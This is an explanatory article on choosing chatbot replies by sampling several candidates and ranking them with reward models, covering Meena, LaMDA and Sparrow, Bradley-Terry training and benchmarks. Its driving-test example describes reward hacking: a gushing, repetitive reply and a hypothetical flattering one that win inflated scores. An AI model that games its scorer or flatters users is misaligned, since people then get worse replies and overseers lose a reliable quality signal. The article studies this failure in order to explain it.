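# Choosing a chatbot's reply by sampling candidates and ranking them with a reward model

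## How a chatbot picks one reply from several

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The model can produce many different replies to the same message, some much better than others. The simplest chatbot generates one reply and sends it. A more careful design generates several, scores each with a second model, and sends the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model, so any improvement comes from choosing among its replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert observes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

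### Drawing a reply one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the conversation and the reply so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the reply. It repeats this process until it draws a special token that marks the end.

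The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product soon becomes tiny, so researchers work with its natural logarithm. Three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 give a probability of 0.06, or a log-probability of −2.8. A reply is more probable when its log-probability is closer to zero.

Because the model draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, two runs on the same message usually differ within a few words, and from then on the probabilities for the next token differ too. Each complete reply drawn this way is a candidate. The reference model is the model that writes the candidates, before any selection is applied.

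A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the candidates vary. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a reply can open only with "Oh", "I'm" or "Ugh", with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the program takes the most probable token every time and the replies stop varying. As it rises without limit, all tokens in the vocabulary become equally likely and the text becomes random. Useful settings lie in between. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) observed in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, the paper that introduced Google's chatbot Meena, that high temperatures favour tokens that are rare in the context, such as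 relevant names, but can also put too much probability on wrong ones. Low temperatures favour common words like articles and prepositions, which are safer but less specific.

Candidates can differ in wording but have much the same content. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes a user who presses the regenerate button ten times and gets ten distinct texts that often cluster around one idea. The chatbot samples each reply independently, so nothing steers the second away from the first. A higher temperature widens the choice at each token but doesn't compare whole replies. The lack of variety matters because selection can do no better than the best candidate in the pool.

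### Scoring the candidates

A reward model takes a conversation and a reply and returns a number. Developers train it on human judgements or on user behaviour, often by asking people which of two replies to the same message they prefer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it by a single property: for a fixed message, replies with higher numbers are preferable to replies with lower ones. Fixing the message matters because comparisons between pairs of replies can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 1.5 therefore means little until it is compared with the score of another reply in the same conversation, such as 0.8.

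In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N candidate replies independently from the reference model, scores each one with the reward model and sends the one with the highest score. With N = 1, this is ordinary sampling. A larger N raises the expected score, though each additional candidate adds less than the one before and still takes computation to generate.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 blog post, gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms for best-of-N, and many papers use the three terms interchangeably. "Rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing samples from a convenient distribution and discarding those that fail a test, so that the rest imitate a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Lambert reserves the term for a training method in which developers generate and score candidates in the same way, then train the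 language model further on the highest-scoring ones. In a given paper, "rejection sampling" may therefore mean choosing replies to show users or choosing replies to train on.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a quick-to-compute substitute for the true reward, which is how good a reply actually is by the designers' standard, such as how helpful or accurate it is. Finding the true reward takes people who check things carefully, which is far too slow to do for every candidate. Goodhart's law, which OpenAI's title mentions, is an adage from economics that a measure like this stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human preferences are also an imperfect guide to the true reward, as OpenAI concedes, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly could still score replies incorrectly by the designers' standard.

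### Measuring how far selection moves the replies

Selection changes which replies users get, and it helps to have a measure of how much. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model draws a reply y, and q(y) the probability that y is the reply the user receives after selection. Then

KL = the sum, over all possible replies y, of q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

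The ratio inside the logarithm compares how often the chatbot sends a reply with selection to how often it would without selection. The formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the replies users receive. The result is zero when selection changes nothing and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through about the smallest case there is. A model has only two possible replies and draws each of them half the time. The reward model gives one a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. Under best-of-2 the worse reply goes out only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time, so the probabilities move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4. The KL divergence is

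3/4 × ln(3/4 ÷ 1/2) + 1/4 × ln(1/4 ÷ 1/2) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

If the chatbot produces the better of two replies half the time, best-of-4 sends that reply 15 times in 16, and the divergence is 0.46 nats. The divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the system draws, because selection can at most double the better reply's frequency.

Real chatbots have far more than two possible replies, and the divergence can grow much larger. OpenAI illustrates the scale with a system that keeps drawing replies until one falls within an accepted set, then sends that reply. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so accepting only the best tenth of replies gives a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3 nats. Developers generally want a good score at a low divergence because, as Beirami and colleagues explain, staying close to the reference model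 implies keeping most of its abilities.

### From Meena's probabilities to learned scores

In 2016 and 2017, if not earlier, researchers used reranking to avoid bland chatbot replies such as "I don't know". Meena, a network with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation, used a version that needed no second model, which Adiwardana and colleagues named sample-and-rank. Meena drew 20 candidates at a temperature of 0.88, which would raise the 60% opening in the example above only to 63%, and sent the candidate to which it gave the highest probability.

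Beam search looks for high-probability replies directly, instead of drawing candidates at random and then picking the most probable. It keeps a fixed number of partial replies, extends each with every possible token and retains only the most probable results. Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena "Why do you like the ocean?" using both methods. Beam search returned ten small variations on "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean, I love the ocean". The sampled candidates mentioned snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. Beam search's top reply scored −1.70 on the paper's measure, which is log-probability divided by the number of tokens, while the top sampled reply scored only −12.98. The most probable replies to this question were therefore poor, and random sampling avoided them.

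One question about the ocean is weak evidence, but the same team also ran a larger test. Crowd workers read replies to 1,477 short conversations and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The team needed the second judgement because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was rated 70% sensible. Drawing 20 candidates instead of one raised the average of the sensible and specific percentages by about 10 points. Replies chosen from 400 candidates were less sensible than those chosen from 20, and barely more specific. This is probably because the most probable of 400 candidates is closer to what beam search finds, and beam search's reply to the ocean question, "Why don't you like the ocean?", did not make sense.

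The 10-point gain was measured against a single random draw, which is a weak baseline. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) compared sample-and-rank with 20 candidates to a tuned beam search that had a minimum reply length and a block on repeated phrases. Human judges read conversations that each version had held with itself and said which speaker they would rather talk to at length. They preferred sample-and-rank by 52% to 48% over roughly 140 comparisons, which is not a significant difference. Choosing from several candidates clearly helped Meena, but there was no strong case for ranking them by probability, and Meena's developers suggested trying other ranking functions. Later dialogue systems, including Google's *LaMDA* (2022) and DeepMind's Sparrow (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022), replaced probability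 with learned scores.

### Four replies to a failed driving test

This invented example shows what changing the score can do. A user writes, "I failed my driving test again." The reference model generates four candidate replies, and a reward model scores them.

| Candidate | Reply | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oh no, I'm sorry to hear that. Better luck next time. | −14 | 0.8 |
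| B | Oh no, I'm sorry. What happened this time, if you want to talk? | −18 | 1.5 |
| C | Ugh, again? That stings. Was it the same thing as last time? | −25 | 1.9 |
| D | So, so sorry! You're amazing, so amazing, truly amazing, you amazing star! | −41 | 2.3 |

All four probabilities are tiny, because even an ordinary sentence is one of a huge number the model could have written. Only the differences between the probabilities matter. Each reply is 11 to 13 words long, so length explains little of those differences.

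Under Meena's rule, the chatbot would send A, the stock phrase. Under best-of-4, it sends D, which is gushing and repetitive. Most people who had just failed a driving test would like D less than B or C.

One drawback of best-of-N is a loss of fluency, meaning how natural and coherent a reply reads. The reward model's score doesn't include log-probability, so best-of-N can choose a reply that the reference model would almost never write. D is about nine million times less probable than C (the gap of 16 in log-probability is a factor of e¹⁶), but best-of-4 chooses D because its reward is 0.4 higher. Developers often use log-probability as an approximate measure of fluency, and here it correctly identifies D as the clumsy reply. However, log-probability also falls with every token added and favours stock phrases. A has a much higher log-probability than C, even though it is no better written.

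The scorer has also made an error in giving D the top score. Perhaps the people whose judgements trained the reward model tended to prefer warm replies, and the model learned to raise the score for each warm word. This pattern is realistic, since Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated replies among those that score well with reward models and badly with human judges. Reward hacking means getting a high score through such an error and not through quality. Drawing more candidates gives a reply like D more chances to turn up, so it can make the reply sent worse, an effect that researchers call overoptimisation.

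D has both faults, so a penalty for low log-probability would deal with both. But a reply can have one fault without the other. A fifth candidate might assure the user, in fluent English, that the examiner must have been wrong. It could be as probable as B and still earn a higher reward than D if the people who supplied the judgements liked being agreed with. The penalty would not catch that reply, and it would count against a funny, unexpected reply that deserved its score.

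## Building the model that scores replies

### From a conversation to a number

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Their input is the whole conversation followed by one candidate reply, because a reply's quality depends on what it answers. "Congratulations!" is a good reply to someone who has passed a driving test, but not to someone who has failed one. The network turns each token of this text into a long list of numbers, and the list for the last token reflects everything before it. In the standard design, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *RRC*, a final layer multiplies each number in the last token's list by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

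A chatbot and its scorer can share most or all of their layers. Google's LaMDA used a single network to write replies and score them. *LaMDA* describes each scoring example as a conversation, a marker, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and a rating of 1 or 0. The developers trained the network to predict only the rating. Since the network had already processed the conversation and the reply while writing it, scoring took only a few more tokens. DeepMind's Sparrow had separate scorers, but they and the chatbot all started from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Its developers froze the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and trained the last 16, so the chatbot and the scorers could use one copy of the frozen layers.

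A scorer's strengths depend on its starting model and its training data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that differed in starting model, data and settings. On maths questions, scorers that began as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family known to be strong at maths, beat scorers that began as Llama-based models ten times the size. A scorer for open-ended chat should therefore probably begin as a model that is good at chat. One collection of training comparisons helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped with factual accuracy, and training on both gave the best average score. Eight of the 18 best scorers had gone through their data twice, although developers usually stop after one pass because they worry that the model will memorise the data.

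### Learning from comparisons

The usual training data are people's choices between two replies, though labels can also come from user behaviour. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

P(A is preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice:

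loss = −ln P(chosen is preferred to rejected) = ln( 1 + exp( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) )

In the driving-test example, candidates C and D scored 1.9 and 2.3. If a person prefers C, the reward model gave that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 40%, so the loss is 0.91. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 60% and the loss 0.51. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise C's score relative to D's. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to D being preferred, here 0.60. If C already led by three points, that probability would be only 0.05, so training concentrates on the comparisons that the model gets wrong or only just gets right.

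Sparrow's developers extended this method to comparisons of several replies. Raters chose the best one, and the formula divided the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials of all the replies' scores. The developers also added a reply from an unrelated conversation to each comparison, which trained the scorer to give off-topic replies lower scores. Comparisons alone can't give the scale a zero point, so raters could also report that every reply was poor, and training then pushed all those scores below zero. This is useful in best-of-N, which otherwise sends the top candidate even when all the candidates are bad.

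A comparison records which reply the rater preferred but not why, so a scorer can learn to reward a surface feature, as it may have done with the warm words in candidate D. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a model may likewise reward detail and politeness even in conversations where they are irrelevant. Developers can give the scorer more information in two main ways, by asking raters narrower questions or by having the scorer write out its reasons.

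### Asking yes-or-no questions

LaMDA's developers asked narrower questions. Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with the chatbot, and five other workers judged whether each of its replies was sensible, specific and interesting. A reply counted as having a quality if at least three of the five said yes. For safety, the developers collected another 8,000 conversations, and in some of them the workers tried to provoke harmful replies. The scorer learned to predict the probability of each label. Its loss was again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, so if the workers called a reply sensible and the scorer had given that label a probability of 80%, the reply added 0.22 to the loss.

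When a classifier gives replies a 95% probability of being safe, developers can check that figure by counting how many of those replies are safe, and they can set a minimum probability. They can't do either with a Bradley–Terry score of 1.9, because it has meaning only in comparison with other scores. Yes-or-no labels are coarse, however. Asked how to throw a ball, a chatbot might say that you pick it up and then throw it, which is both sensible and specific. A reply that explains how to hold the ball and swing the arm is much better but gets the same two labels. LaMDA's developers added interestingness as a third quality for this reason. A comparison between the two replies would have captured the difference without anyone having to name it.

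Narrow questions also seem to produce better labels. Sparrow had 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Its rule model took a conversation and one rule and predicted whether the chatbot had broken that rule. To test this approach, the developers had people judge the same conversations against specific rules about harm and against one general rule. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one.

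The developers then trained two classifiers on the same few hundred conversations, one that took a rule as input and one that only judged whether a conversation was safe. They tested how well each could tell whether any rule had been broken. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the first classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The rules may not account for the whole gap, because the first classifier also answered in words while the second used an added output layer.

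### Scorers that write a critique first

A generative reward model is a language model that explains its judgments in writing. It typically takes a conversation and two replies, writes a critique comparing them, and picks one. Developers can prompt an existing chatbot to do this, in which case researchers call it an LLM judge. They can also train a model on preference data, rewarding it whenever its pick matches the human choice.

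Because there are only two possible verdicts, a worthless critique can easily end in the right one, and that reward then reinforces the critique. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also judging the critique itself. It uses 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with critiques written by people, to train a second model. This model lists the points a good critique of a given pair should make, then checks which of them the scorer's critique gets right, leaves out or gets wrong. With m points right, u left out and e wrong, the scorer receives a credit of 2m / (2m + u + 2e), but only if its verdict is also correct. Three right, one left out and one wrong gives 6/9, or 0.67. The second model is needed only during training. The method improved two fairly small scorers, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, on all seven benchmarks tested, including creative writing and open-ended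 requests.

Writing a critique seems to help with ranking. Wang and colleagues trained a generative and an ordinary reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same comparisons, and the generative one ranked replies significantly better on two benchmarks. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers turned its verdicts into scores for training a chatbot. They used the probability of the verdict as the score, but after writing a critique the model tends to give its verdict a probability close to 1, so the score shows little about how much better one reply is. Best-of-N is less affected by this problem because it only requires picking out the best candidate.

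A generative reward model needs more computation than an ordinary one. For eight candidates, an ordinary model calculates eight scores, while a generative model that compares every pair writes 28 critiques. A knockout tournament would take only seven, but Wang and colleagues point out that the verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that the winner depends on the order of the matches. Their remedy is to repeat each comparison, take the majority verdict and look for the ranking that overrides the fewest votes, which takes even more computation. A less demanding version compares each candidate with a few fixed reference replies. Chatbots trained with rewards from rankings like these did better than those trained with verdict probabilities, scoring 41.3% rather than 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

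The model can also reason about each reply separately before scoring it. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating the written reasoning as a hidden step before the score, and reports better results than earlier methods that rewarded correct verdicts.

It is less clear whether the extra computation is worthwhile for chat. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, rates generative models as usually better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but its direct comparisons come from reasoning tasks. In one, choosing from 16 answers to school maths problems, a generative scorer reached 93.4% accuracy and an ordinary one 91.0%. Results on broader benchmarks are mixed. *Think Twice* (2025) found that models that write a critique before scoring did not consistently beat ordinary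 scorers. Across three benchmarks, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 64.3, while the best ordinary scorer averaged 78.8. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter model, which reviews its first analysis in a second pass, averaged 84.2. In Malik and colleagues' tests, an ordinary scorer with 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1, ahead of Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5.

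Language models have improved much since those tests, and a current one would probably be a better judge. But it would still have to write its critiques while the user waits, so an ordinary reward model is the sensible default for live chat. A generative reward model is easier to justify for checking the scorer's choices afterwards.

### Combining several criteria

A reply has to be both helpful and harmless, and a reward model that judges one quality well may judge the other badly. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on both qualities in their benchmark, *RMB*. Among the top ten models, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Ten models give only a rough estimate, but the result is a reason to score the two qualities separately, which then requires a rule for combining the scores.

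LaMDA's rule had two stages. The system first discarded every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The developers gave sensibleness three times the weight because this worked well for all their measures. As an invented example, suppose a user says "I love Eurovision". The reply "Me too" might get probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.10 for specific and 0.05 for interesting, a total of 3.0. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" might get 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, a total of 3.8, and would win even though it is slightly less likely to make sense. The safety score is not part of the sum, so being interesting cannot make up for being unsafe.

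LaMDA's replies became both safer and better, and crowd workers judged 92.3% of them sensible. The developers also used the scorers to filter 2.5 million turns of conversation down to 800,000 good ones and trained the chatbot on those. They reported the combined effect, so the improvement can't be attributed to selection alone.

Sparrow, which could search the web, combined its scores by multiplication. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* calls its procedure reranking@8, which is best-of-8 with a particular mix of candidates:

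1. The chatbot writes four replies without searching.
2. It writes two search queries, and the system fetches two results for each.
3. The chatbot writes one reply based on each of the four results.
4. The preference model and the rule model score all eight replies, and the system sends the one with the highest combined score.

The combined score is

exp(R) / ( exp(R) + exp(R̄) ) × ( p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ )^(1/n)

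R is the reply's preference score and R̄ is the average preference score on a set of validation data. The first factor uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the preference score into the probability that a person would prefer this reply to an average one. Each p is the probability that the chatbot has followed one of the n rules. The second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities, the nth root of their product.

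The same score determines whether Sparrow cites a source, since replies with and without evidence are ranked together. Sparrow's choice matched the raters' view of whether a reply needed evidence about 90% of the time. The table shows how often raters found a reply with evidence both plausible and supported by its source.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Smaller number of candidates | Best-of-8 |
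|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a written prompt | 70% (one reply) | 71% |
| Chinchilla fine-tuned on good replies | 57% (one reply) | 76% |
| Chinchilla after reinforcement learning | 68% (best-of-2) | 78% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 2 to 4 points. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write replies that earn higher scores from the reward models. Even after this training, choosing from eight candidates instead of two added 10 points. The prompted model gained almost nothing on this measure, but best-of-8 raised the share of replies that cited evidence when they needed it from 70% to 88%. When raters compared whole replies, they preferred all three models more often with reranking. Reinforcement learning combined with best-of-8 did best overall, and people who tried to make that version break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

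The geometric mean has a serious weakness as a safeguard. Suppose a reply almost certainly breaks one rule, with a probability of 0.05 of having followed it, and scores 0.98 on the other 22. The geometric mean is

( 0.05 × 0.98²² )^(1/23) = 0.86

A reply that scores 0.98 on all 23 rules gets a combined score of 0.98, so a nearly certain violation lowers the combined score by only 12%. If the harmless reply has an average preference score, the offending one ranks higher once its preference score is 0.28 higher, which is less than the gap between C and D in the driving-test example. The 23rd root weakens the penalty, and each rule the developers add weakens it further. Without the root, the combined scores would be 0.03 for the offending reply and 0.63 for the harmless one.

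A threshold avoids the problem. A system that rejects any candidate scoring below 0.5 on any rule would reject this reply, however much people would like it. But the classifier's probabilities then have to be reasonably accurate near the cut-off, and the system needs something to send when it has rejected every candidate. LaMDA applies a threshold first and then ranks the remaining candidates, which still looks like the better order for rules that a chatbot must not break.

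Dilution may be one reason Sparrow's training and reranking did not reduce violations of the rules on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions. The developers suggest other causes, including too little training data for these rules and web pages that seemed to support the offending replies. They also note that many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked with the rules and may have picked replies that broke them. Such a reply would have a high preference score, and one low rule score among 23 would do little to lower its ranking.

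### Checking the scorer before using it

The simplest test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the better reply higher. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a standard measure, with a collection of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected reply. Best-of-N is harder because the best of eight candidates, for example, has to outscore seven others, and a single bad reply with an inflated score is enough to beat it.

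*RMB* tests how well scorers pick the best reply from a list. Zhou and colleagues took about 3,200 messages from real users, collected replies from 14 language models and had GPT-4 grade them. A scorer passes a list only if it ranks the best reply above every worse one. Scores on lists were 17.5% lower on average than scores on pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 84% to 71% on helpfulness. Some drop is inevitable, because guessing succeeds less often on a list than on a pair.

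To see which test best predicts success in use, the researchers had the ordinary scorers each choose from five candidate replies and measured the quality of the choices on separate benchmarks. Rankings from the list test generally matched the results better than rankings from the pairwise test, and *RewardBench* matched them poorly. However, GPT-4's grades agreed with human annotators only about 75% of the time.

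*RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues' successor to *RewardBench*, gives a reward model one correct reply and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The researchers then had 113 reward models choose from 16 candidates on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's *RewardBench 2* score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87, which is high enough to help a developer pick a scorer for best-of-N. However, most of the seven benchmarks cover maths, coding, factual questions and exact instructions, and only one consists of open-ended requests, so the correlation may be lower for casual conversation.

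Part of *RewardBench 2* tests reward models on prompts that have several equally good replies, which are common in chat. For example, a chatbot asked to name a colour of the rainbow can correctly say red or green. To pass, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong must be larger than the spread among the right answers. A reward model that strongly preferred "green" would fail, and using it in a live chatbot would make replies more alike for no benefit.

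The choice of replies in a test can matter as much as their number. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs. They first measured the degree of overoptimisation for each of 14 reward models. They sampled up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 maths problems, had the reward model choose from larger and larger pools, and plotted the score of its choices alongside their actual accuracy. The degree of overoptimisation was the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in that degree that each test could explain.

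| Right solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | r² with two different chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| One, by a human | One, by an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 and 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 and 0.60 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 and 0.84 |

The test in the top row has the same design as the maths part of *RewardBench*, and it predicted almost nothing. The right solutions, written by humans, averaged 219 tokens and the wrong ones, written by machines, averaged 407, so a scorer could separate them by length or style without checking the maths. Once a machine had rewritten the right solutions, even a test comparing one right solution with one wrong one was informative. Tests with several right and several wrong solutions from varied models did better, especially when a scorer passed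 only if it ranked every right solution above every wrong one. Kim and colleagues warn against tuning a test to maximise this r², since the designs that tracked overoptimisation most closely were not the best at predicting results after reinforcement learning. Their follow-up experiments covered code and safety but not open-ended chat, which has no answer key.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for pairwise accuracy. The researchers used each of nine popular reward models to train a version of the same chatbot, then put the versions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous replies. After 12,190 votes, the best predictor of a version's rating was its reward model's pairwise accuracy on earlier votes from the same site. *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Four of the nine reward models,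 including the largest by far, produced chatbots that rated no higher than the original.

This experiment tested training rather than best-of-N and covered only nine models, but its result fits with the maths results. Pairs can be a good test when they consist of realistic replies that real users have compared, but a poor one when some superficial feature reveals which reply is better.

High accuracy is unlikely on such pairs. In the same data, the best ordinary scorer agreed with users' votes 67% of the time and a panel of LLM judges 69%. Zhou and colleagues report that human labellers usually agree with one another 70% to 80% of the time, so a score in the high sixties may be close to the best achievable. A scorer at that level still makes many errors, and best-of-N can select replies that it wrongly rates highly.

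Public benchmarks do not contain the candidates that a particular chatbot writes, so its developers need their own test. Frick and colleagues offer a good example. They drew 32 replies to each prompt from a single chatbot and calculated the true quality of the reply each reward model chose from pools of every size up to 32. With a useful reward model, the quality of the chosen reply rises as the pool grows. On one coding benchmark, it eventually fell for many reward models.

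For open-ended chat, people would have to rate the true quality of each candidate. Rating 16 candidates in each of 200 conversations takes 3,200 ratings, but the developers could then reuse them to compare any number of scorers at any N up to 16. They should also compare the scorers on each type of conversation separately, because in Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted users' votes better than its average accuracy did.

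## Generating the candidates and deciding how many

Developers shape the pool of candidates through the sampling settings, the prompt and the number of draws.

### Getting variety into the pool

Besides the temperature, many systems use a limit called top-p, which removes the least likely tokens. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that at each step, the program samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The earlier reply could open with "Oh" (60%), "I'm" (30%) or "Ugh" (10%). With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps "Oh" and "I'm" and never draws "Ugh". Candidate C in the driving-test example opens with "Ugh", so it could not enter the pool however many replies the system drew.

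Even sampling settings that allow varied replies often produce near-duplicates. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies from each model they tested to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages, at a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.9. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests. With min-p, a sampling rule whose cut-off moves with the model's confidence, and a temperature of 2.0, about 61% of pairs still exceeded 0.8.

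Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies that answered one request with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess repetition remains. The same researchers asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the share was 85% among replies that offered only one metaphor. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case. At a rate of 85%, about half of best-of-4 pools would contain only river metaphors, and the scorer could then choose only between wordings of one idea.

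Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. For the driving-test message, a developer could ask for one reply that sympathises, one that asks what happened, one that jokes and one that explains how to book another test. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) builds a similar idea into the sampling. The model first uses a high temperature to write what it intends to say, then a lower one to write the reply. In an instruction-tuning experiment, this gave higher rewards than using one temperature throughout, for the same amount of variety, but it made no difference on another benchmark.

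Training also affects variety, and most chatbots have been through reinforcement learning. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a base model's answers differed in score in 45% of groups of three, and a common reinforcement learning method cut this to 11%. But the base model's variety was of little use, since its pools of 30 answers to multi-step questions contained an average of four distinct answers and fewer than one that was also competent. Its best answers scored 0.42, compared with 0.73 after conventional training. A method that trained the model to give varied answers reached 0.83, and raising the temperature of the conventionally trained model did not close the gap.

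### Matching the temperature to N

The best temperature for a mix of easy and hard messages depends on the number of draws. Suppose a low temperature produces a good reply to an easy message 90% of the time and to a hard message 1% of the time, while the rates at a high temperature are 60% and 5%. With one draw, the low temperature is better on average, at 46% against 33%. With 16 draws, either setting is almost certain to produce at least one good reply to the easy message. For the hard message, the chance is 15% at the low temperature and 56% at the high one, so the high temperature is now clearly better. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) notes that the best temperature for any single message is the same however many draws are made. More draws favour high temperatures because the easy messages stop affecting the comparison.

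A developer could mix temperatures within a pool, as *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* does with 0.2 and 0.8. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calculated the best possible mix for several models and datasets and found that it usually did little better than a single temperature tuned to the number of draws.

That result assumes a perfect scorer, since it measures the chance that at least one answer in the pool is correct. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports signs that a real scorer may pick random, noisy outputs as the best at high temperatures. It therefore makes sense to tune the temperature with the scorer and the N that the chatbot will use.

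### When every candidate has the same fault

If each draw has a probability p of avoiding some fault, the chance that at least one of N candidates avoids it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that any one candidate is good, is 20%, four candidates give a 59% chance of at least one good reply, and 16 give 97%. If p is 1%, even 64 candidates give only 47%. If p is zero, sampling more candidates doesn't help. For example, if the fee for a driving test has gone up since the model was trained, every candidate that mentions the fee may give the old figure, and the reward model can then only pick the best-written of these wrong answers.

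Drawing more samples or raising the temperature does little here, because the model lacks the information. The remedy is to change the model's input, as Sparrow did by generating half of its candidates from search results. The system also needs a way to detect when every candidate is bad, such as the zero point that Sparrow's scorer learned from raters who found every reply poor. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model with a similar zero point, but the standard a reply must meet varies with the message. It is higher for factual questions than for creative requests, where people tolerate small errors.

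### How much a larger N improves the score

Suppose a system draws N candidates, keeps the one with the highest score, and then draws one more reply for comparison. All N + 1 replies came from the same model in the same way, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra reply has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring highest, so the selected reply outscores it with probability N/(N + 1). This is 80% for four candidates and 94% for 16.

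The argument ignores ties. Beirami and colleagues proved that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate, which comes close to it when repeated replies are rare. In their model with two equally likely replies, best-of-4 has a win rate of 72% with ties counted as half a win, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large N is.

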